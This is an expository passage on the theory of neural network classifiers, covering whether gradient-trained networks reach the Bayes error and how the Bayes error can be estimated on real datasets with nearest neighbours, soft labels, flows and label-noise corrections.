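Matthew Colbrook, Vegard Antun and Anders Hansen (2022) showed that whether training can find an accurate network can depend on the accuracy required. For any whole number $K>2$, they construct problems, related to reconstructing images from incomplete measurements, for which accurate and stable networks exist but no training algorithm produces a network with $K$ correct digits with probability above one half. For the same problems, some algorithm achieves $K-1$ digits but needs arbitrarily many data, and $K-2$ digits are possible with few data. A classifier usually needs very few correct digits, except close to the decision boundary.

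### Infinitely wide and deep networks

Farago and Lugosi's consistent classifier requires the network with the fewest training errors, which is hard to find according to the hardness results. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, instead analysed networks trained by gradient descent, in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth.

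In a very wide network, under a suitable scaling, each weight barely moves during training. The output is then almost linear in the changes to the weights, so gradient descent fits a linear combination of fixed random functions, which are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights at their starting values. The result depends only on the inner products of these derivatives at pairs of inputs, which define the neural tangent kernel. Radhakrishnan and colleagues study how this kernel changes as layers are added, assuming that the inputs lie on the part of the unit sphere where no coordinate is negative.

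The activation $\sigma$ affects the outcome through the mean of $\sigma(z)$ and the mean of its derivative $\sigma'(z)$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. To compare the cases, we place the inputs of the running example evenly along a quarter of a circle. As the number of examples grows, the errors approach the following values.

| Activation | Mean of $\sigma$ | Mean of $\sigma'$ | Resulting classifier | Limiting error |
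|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | not 0 | not 0 | majority vote of all training labels | 0.50 |
| $(t^2-1)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 0 | label of the nearest training input | 0.33 |
| a polynomial of degree 7 | 0 | not 0 | vote weighted by 1/distance | 0.25 |

Only the weighted vote reaches the Bayes error. With the ReLU, the kernel tends to the same value for every pair of different inputs, so each training label counts equally wherever the new input lies. The second activation squares the inner product of two inputs at each layer. After ten layers, an inner product of 0.9 has become about $10^{52}$ times as large as one of 0.8, so the nearest training input outweighs all others.

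The weighted vote comes from a balance between the two effects. For inputs on a two-dimensional sphere, Radhakrishnan and colleagues give the activation $(t^3+(\sqrt6-3)t)/\sqrt{12}$, which turns an inner product $z$ into $(z+z^3)/2$ at the next layer. A small $z$ roughly halves at each layer. If $z$ is close to 1, its distance from 1 roughly doubles, so 0.99 becomes 0.980, 0.961, 0.924 and then 0.857. A pair whose inner product starts at distance $\delta$ from 1 therefore stays near 1 for about $\log_2(1/\delta)$ layers while the inner products of distant pairs keep halving, and its inner product ends up larger than theirs by a factor of about $1/\delta$. On the sphere, $\delta$ is half the squared distance between the two inputs, so the weight of a training example is inversely proportional to its squared distance from the input being classified.

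In general the weights behave like $1/\text{distance}^\alpha$ for nearby examples, where

$$\alpha=-\,\frac{2\ln\big(\mathbf{E}[\sigma'(z)]^2\big)}{\ln \mathbf{E}[\sigma'(z)^2]},$$

with $\sigma$ scaled so that $\mathbf{E}[\sigma(z)^2]=1$. The classifier reaches the Bayes error if $\alpha$ equals the dimension $d$ of the sphere. To see why, group the training examples by distance, with each group twice as far away as the last. Each group has about $2^d$ times as many examples as the one before, and each example has $2^{-\alpha}$ times the weight. If $\alpha=d$, all groups have the same total weight. As the data grow, new groups appear closer and closer to the input, so nearby examples dominate without any single one deciding the vote. If $\alpha$ is larger than $d$, the nearest few examples decide, and if it is smaller, distant examples do.

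This convergence is slow. In two dimensions with a million examples, the closest example is typically about 0.001 away, so examples more than 0.1 away still have about a third of the weight. Reducing their share to a thirtieth would take about $10^{60}$ examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the known rate is logarithmic and leave open whether finite networks that fit every label can do as well.

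The majority vote is not a description of the ReLU networks people use, which have finite depth. The result shows that, for very deep networks in this regime, the activation decides whether gradient descent can reach the Bayes error at all, although every nonpolynomial activation is universal. (The cubic polynomial above is not universal with one hidden layer, but depth raises the degree.)

### Finite networks trained by gradient descent

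Ziwei Ji, Justin Li and Matus Telgarsky proved in 2021 that shallow ReLU networks reach the Bayes error if gradient descent on the logistic loss stops early. Their theorem covers general distributions with noisy labels. It also shows that the logistic function of the network's output approaches $\eta$, so the network gives accurate probabilities. The required number of units, examples and steps depends on how complex the true log-odds are. They do not prove that stopping early is necessary, but they show that when there is only one input variable, a classifier that fits the labels and behaves simply between neighbouring examples cannot be consistent. For example, joining the training points with straight lines in the previous section gave a limiting error of 0.33 instead of 0.25.

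In 2022, Selina Drews and Michael Kohler proved that gradient descent on finite networks with far more weights than examples can be universally consistent. Their regression estimate consists of many small deep networks side by side, which gradient descent trains together from a suitable random start, with a small step size and a prescribed number of steps. Its mean squared distance from the regression function tends to zero as the sample grows, for every distribution whose responses have finite variance. Labels of 0 and 1 always have finite variance, so by the plug-in inequality the error of the thresholded network tends to $L^*$ for every distribution. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and its step sizes and starting weights are chosen for the proof.

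Faster rates need much stronger assumptions. Ko and Huo survey proofs that gradient descent on two-layer or convolutional networks converges exponentially fast. One proof assumes, roughly, that the inputs have a strongly log-concave density, such as a Gaussian. Others make assumptions which imply that the input determines the label.

### What random features avoid and what they give up

A random-feature classifier has none of these search problems, because its hidden weights are fixed and fitting the output weights is a convex problem. The hardness proofs rely on having to choose which units are active on which examples, and here the random draw fixes that choice before training.

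For random features, we also know which classifier gradient descent approaches when many weights fit the training data perfectly. Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality of max-margin classifiers*, study this case when $d$, $n$ and $N$ grow in proportion. Once $N/n$ exceeds a constant, the features separate the two labels. Gradient descent on the logistic loss then converges in direction to the max-margin classifier, which maximises the lowest score in favour of a correct training label among output weights of a given length. For Gaussian inputs whose labels depend on a single direction, they prove that this classifier has the same limiting test error as one in a simpler Gaussian model, where others had already derived formulas for the error. No comparable general theory exists for networks that train their hidden weights.

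Furman and colleagues observe that a kernel classifier takes about as much computation to evaluate as to learn, so it cannot represent functions that are easy to compute but hard to learn. Parities of 30 inputs are difficult for both random features and trained networks, but for different reasons. Random features have an approximation error because they need hundreds of millions of units. Trained networks have an optimisation error because a few units would be enough, but gradient descent does not find them.

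Training the hidden weights helps on targets with a simple structure that gradients can detect. For example, there are 27,405 parities of four inputs out of 30. By the projection argument that Barron used, any 1,000 fixed features leave at least 96% of the squared size of these parities unexplained on average. This bound is for squared error, and the known lower bounds for classification error are much weaker. In the experiments of Barak and colleagues, networks with only ten trained ReLU units learned such parities with no errors on 8,192 test inputs. Barak and colleagues add that no fixed kernel of moderate size can fit all these parities with a large margin, so a network that learns them must find the relevant inputs during training.

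## Measuring the distance to the Bayes error on real data

The Bayes error of a parity is zero by construction, so a trained network's error probability equals its excess risk. For photographs or medical records, nobody knows $L^*$. A test set gives a reliable estimate of a classifier's own error, but no method can estimate $L^*$ from ordinary labelled examples for every distribution. Researchers therefore add information, such as several labels for each input, or make assumptions about the distribution.

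### Why the test error is easy and $L^*$ is not

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap between a classifier's test error rate and its error probability, for any classifier and any distribution, provided the test examples played no part in training. With 10,000 test examples, the gap is at most 0.0136 with 95% confidence. Comparing 1,000 classifiers on the same test set raises this bound only to 0.023, provided nobody used the test set to design them.

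By contrast, Devroye and colleagues prove that for every sample size $n$, every method of estimating $L^*$ from $n$ labelled examples and every $\varepsilon>0$, there is a distribution on which the estimate is off by at least $1/4-\varepsilon$ on average.

The proof reuses the distributions that ruled out universal rates, in which the inputs are uniform on $K$ points and one coin flip fixes the label of each point, so $L^*=0$. It adds a distribution in which every example's label is a fresh coin flip, so $L^*=1/2$. If $K$ is so large that the $n$ inputs are all different, the labels are $n$ independent coin flips in both cases, so the data can't be used to tell the cases apart. Any estimate's distances from 0 and $1/2$ add up to at least $1/2$, so its average error over the two cases is at least $1/4$. With a million examples and $K=10^{14}$, the inputs are all different with probability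 0.995.

The Bayes error $L^*$ lies between 0 and $1/2$, so the constant estimate $1/4$ is never off by more than $1/4$. No estimator has a smaller worst-case error. The test error of any classifier bounds $L^*$ from above, but when inputs never repeat, no lower bound other than zero is reliable for every distribution.

One could instead train a universally consistent classifier and use its test error as the estimate. This converges to $L^*$, but the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Devroye and colleagues add that this estimate cannot show how far that classifier is from the optimum, because the same number would be both the classifier's measured error and the estimate of $L^*$.

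### Nearest neighbours

In the proof, two independent labels for the same input would settle the matter, since they would disagree half the time if $L^*=1/2$ and never if $L^*=0$. Ordinary datasets rarely contain such pairs, but they may contain two inputs that are close together. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training input, uses this. As the data grow, its error tends to $L_{NN}=\mathbf{E}[2\eta(X)(1-\eta(X))]$, the probability that two independent labels for the same input disagree. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed in 1967 that

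$$L^*\le L_{NN}\le 2L^*(1-L^*).$$

To see why, let $r$ be the smaller of $\eta$ and $1-\eta$ at some input. The two labels disagree with probability $2r(1-r)$, which is at least $r$ because $r\le 1/2$. The upper bound holds because $r(1-r)$ is a concave function of $r$, so its average is at most its value at the average $r$, which is $L^*$. Solving for $L^*$ gives

$$\tfrac12\big(1-\sqrt{1-2L_{NN}}\big)\le L^*\le L_{NN}.$$

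In the running example $L_{NN}=1/3$, so $L^*$ is between 0.211 and 0.333. The true value is 0.25.

The lower bound is computed from the limiting error $L_{NN}$, but the error at a finite sample size can be much higher, especially with many inputs. If the rule still erred 40% of the time in the running example, the formula would give a lower bound of 0.276, which is above the true $L^*$. $L_{NN}$ is also as hard to estimate as $L^*$, which Devroye and colleagues leave as an exercise to prove.

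An experiment by Naeini and colleagues shows that a neighbourhood estimate of the Bayes error can make a classifier look much closer to optimal than it is. The inputs have 20 dimensions, and the four classes are Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations of 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Integrating the densities gives a Bayes error of $L^*\approx 0.265$. With 25,600 training examples, an estimator that compares the classes' frequencies in a small ball around each point gave 0.281, and the best network had a test error of 0.285. The network's error was therefore within 0.004 of the estimate, but about 0.02 above the true Bayes error.

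### Several labels for each input

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate $L^*$ without looking at the inputs. If the value $\eta(x_i)$, called a soft label, is known for each of $n$ random inputs, the average of $\min(\eta(x_i),1-\eta(x_i))$ is an unbiased estimate of $L^*$. With 10,000 soft labels, the estimate is within 0.007 of $L^*$ with 95% confidence, whatever the input dimension. A hospital could compute this estimate from doctors' stated confidence without storing patient records.

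In practice, the share of $m$ annotators who choose label 1 stands in for $\eta$. This share fluctuates, which pulls the estimate down. With one annotator, the share is always 0 or 1 and the estimate is zero. In the running example, the estimate for an even number $m$ of annotators averages

$$\frac{m}{4(m+1)},$$

which is 0.167 for two annotators and 0.245 for fifty. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* proves that this shortfall is of order $1/m$ if $\eta$ stays away from $1/2$, and never worse than order $1/\sqrt m$.

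| Task | Estimated $L^*$ | Error of a strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, five kinds of clothing against the other five | 3.48% | 3.85% (ResNet-18) |
| CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles | above 0.05% | 0.05% (Vision Transformer) |
| Papers accepted or rejected at the ICLR conference, 2017–2023 | 6.8% to 9.6%, depending on the year | none |

For Fashion-MNIST, Ishida and colleagues collected their own annotations and scored the network against a randomly drawn annotator's label. The network's error is within 0.4 percentage points of the estimated Bayes error. They used no data augmentation or extensive tuning, so these could probably close some of the gap.

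On CIFAR-10, the Vision Transformer's error is lower than the estimated Bayes error, which looks impossible because the Bayes error is the lowest any classifier can achieve. Ishida and colleagues first suspected overfitting to the test set, but the network's error was also below the estimate on a version without duplicated images and on a freshly collected test set. They attribute the discrepancy to the labels. The makers of CIFAR-10 searched the web for each class, shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, and asked people only to remove mistakes. The estimate uses labels from roughly 50 annotators per image, who saw only the shrunken image and had to choose among ten classes, so they disagreed more. The $\eta$ in the estimate therefore differs from the one for the original CIFAR-10 labels. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against the annotators' labels, its error was about equal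 to the estimate or slightly higher.

This also undermines the bound of 0.00276 that *Practical estimation* gives for the shortfall on this task. The calculation assumes that $L^*$ is at most the Vision Transformer's error of 0.0005, which is true for the original labels but probably not for the annotators' labels, to which the estimate refers.

The same paper corrects distorted soft labels by isotonic calibration, using one original label per image. This method sorts the images by their soft labels, then replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence that best fits the original labels in squared error. If the soft labels order the images correctly by $\eta$, the corrected estimate converges to the $L^*$ of the original labels, with an error of order $n^{-1/3}$.

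Calibration alone does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the Bayes error $L^*$. A score is calibrated if, for every value $s$ it takes, a fraction $s$ of the inputs with that score have label 1. With two equally common classes, a constant score of $1/2$ is calibrated and gives an estimate of 0.5, even if the classes are perfectly separable and $L^* = 0$. In general, a calibrated score gives the lowest error possible for a classifier that sees only the score, which can be far above $L^*$.

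The ICLR figures have the same limitation. Ishida and colleagues convert each paper's average review score into a probability of acceptance, so the 6.8% to 9.6% measures how well scores predict decisions. *Practical estimation* describes the Bayes error of this task as the chance that an ideal reviewer rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. That description assumes the conference's decisions are correct on average, which cannot be verified from the data.

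### Models whose Bayes error is computable

Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, replace the unknown distribution by a fitted one. They train a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network that turns Gaussian noise into images, with a separate Gaussian mean for each class and a shared covariance. Since no function of the input lowers the Bayes error, neither the network nor its inverse can, so the Bayes error of the generated images equals that of the Gaussians. For two equally common classes it is

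$$1-\Phi(\Delta/2),$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the means in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. For more classes they integrate numerically, which is practical up to colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

Scaling up the noise raises the Bayes error. If $\Delta=4$, the Bayes error is 2.3%, and doubling the standard deviation raises it to 15.9%. Theisen and colleagues scaled the noise in this way to generate imitations of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with known Bayes errors, then trained strong networks on them. In some cases, but not all, the networks came very close to the Bayes error. This is better evidence about training than any estimate on real data, because the Bayes error is known exactly.

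The result is weaker evidence about the real datasets, since it is the exact Bayes error of an approximate distribution. With two classes, the log-odds of the label are a linear function of the Gaussian noise, so $\eta$ comes arbitrarily close to 0 and 1. If 5% of the real labels were wrong at random, $\eta$ would stay between 0.05 and 0.95, and no flow of this kind could reproduce that. The method does agree with the annotators in ranking Fashion-MNIST as harder than CIFAR-10.

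### An upper bound obtained by training

Naeini and colleagues derive a bound on $L^*$ that a network can minimise directly. For two classes with frequencies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and any function $h$ with values between $-1$ and 0,

$$L^*\le \pi_2+\pi_2\,\mathbf{E}_2[h(X)]-\pi_1\,\mathbf{E}_1[h(X)],$$

where $\mathbf{E}_j$ averages over inputs of class $j$. The right-hand side has a simple meaning. It is the error probability of a classifier that picks class 2 with probability $-h(x)$, so the inequality holds because no classifier beats $L^*$. It becomes an equality when $h$ is the Bayes classifier. With more than two classes, the lowest value of the bound can be up to nearly twice $L^*$.

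The loss built from this bound, BOLT, lowered the test error in all five comparisons with the usual cross-entropy loss:

| Dataset | Classes | Cross-entropy | BOLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| MNIST | 10 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 8.4% | 7.4% |
| IMDb film reviews | 2 | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 2 | 10.1% | 8.7% |

Each error is, up to sampling error, a loose upper bound on $L^*$. On MNIST, for example, a network had already reached 0.21% error in 2013. Naeini and colleagues estimate $L^*$ itself for only one of these five datasets, MNIST, using the small-ball estimator from their Gaussian experiment. The training bound alone cannot show that a classifier is near the optimum, because it gives no lower bound on $L^*$.

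### Wrong labels and ambiguous inputs

*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) lists mislabelled samples and measurement noise among the causes of class overlap that a classifier may be unable to correct. They need different remedies. Suppose a classifier disagrees with 3% of the test labels. If the classifier is right and those labels are wrong, correcting them brings its test error to zero. If the images are too blurred to show which class they belong to, relabelling them won't help, but a better camera would lower $L^*$.

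Random mistakes in the test labels also shift every measured error in a predictable way. If each label is wrong with probability $p$, regardless of the input, a classifier with true error $L$ has a measured error of

$$p+(1-2p)L.$$

With $p=0.01$, a classifier whose true error is 0.5% has a measured error of about 1.5%, mostly because of label noise. The same formula applies to the Bayes classifier, so label noise raises the lowest achievable measured error. It also slightly shrinks the differences between classifiers.

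FeeBee, a test for Bayes error estimators that Cedric Renggli and colleagues published in 2021, replaces a growing share $\rho$ of the labels with random ones, which moves the Bayes error to $\rho/2+(1-\rho)L^*$, and measures how far the estimates fall outside the range this allows. In *Practical estimation*, the estimates from isotonic calibration fell outside the range by 0.003 on average on CIFAR-10, and those from beta calibration, which fits a three-parameter curve, by 0.024. The test can expose a bad estimator, but on the original labels it accepts any estimate between zero and the error of the best known classifier, and the true Bayes error could be anywhere in that range.

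### When the distribution changes

All these estimates, like the approximation theorems, refer to one distribution. After training, the distribution of the inputs may change while $\eta$ stays the same. The Bayes classifier is still the best rule, but $L^*$ and the excess risk can both change. In the running example, if the inputs move from the whole interval to $[0.4,0.6]$, the Bayes error rises from 0.25 to 0.45, and the excess risk of a classifier with its threshold at 0.6 rises from 0.01 to 0.05.

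The factor of five is the largest increase possible here, where $B=5$. If the new distribution gives no region more than $B$ times its old probability, the excess-risk formula implies that the excess risk grows by at most a factor of $B$. There is no such limit if new inputs fall where the old distribution had no probability, because a network may approximate $\eta$ perfectly on the old inputs and be wrong on every new one.

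A change in $\eta$ moves the optimal boundary. Suppose $\eta(x)=x$ becomes $\eta(x)=x^2$, with inputs still uniform. The best threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.707 and the Bayes error falls to 0.195. The previously optimal classifier still errs exactly 25% of the time, so monitoring its error rate alone would not reveal that its excess risk has risen from 0 to 0.055.

Even a careful attempt to repeat a benchmark can change the distribution. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built CIFAR-10.1 in 2018 to resemble the original test set as closely as possible, but deep networks' error rates were 4 to 10 percentage points higher on it. Models that did better on the old test set also did better on the new one, which suggests that the increase came more from a change in the images than from memorised answers. Overfitting could still explain part of the increase, because the original test set had been public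 for years and, as Ishida and colleagues report, about 3% of its images have duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set.
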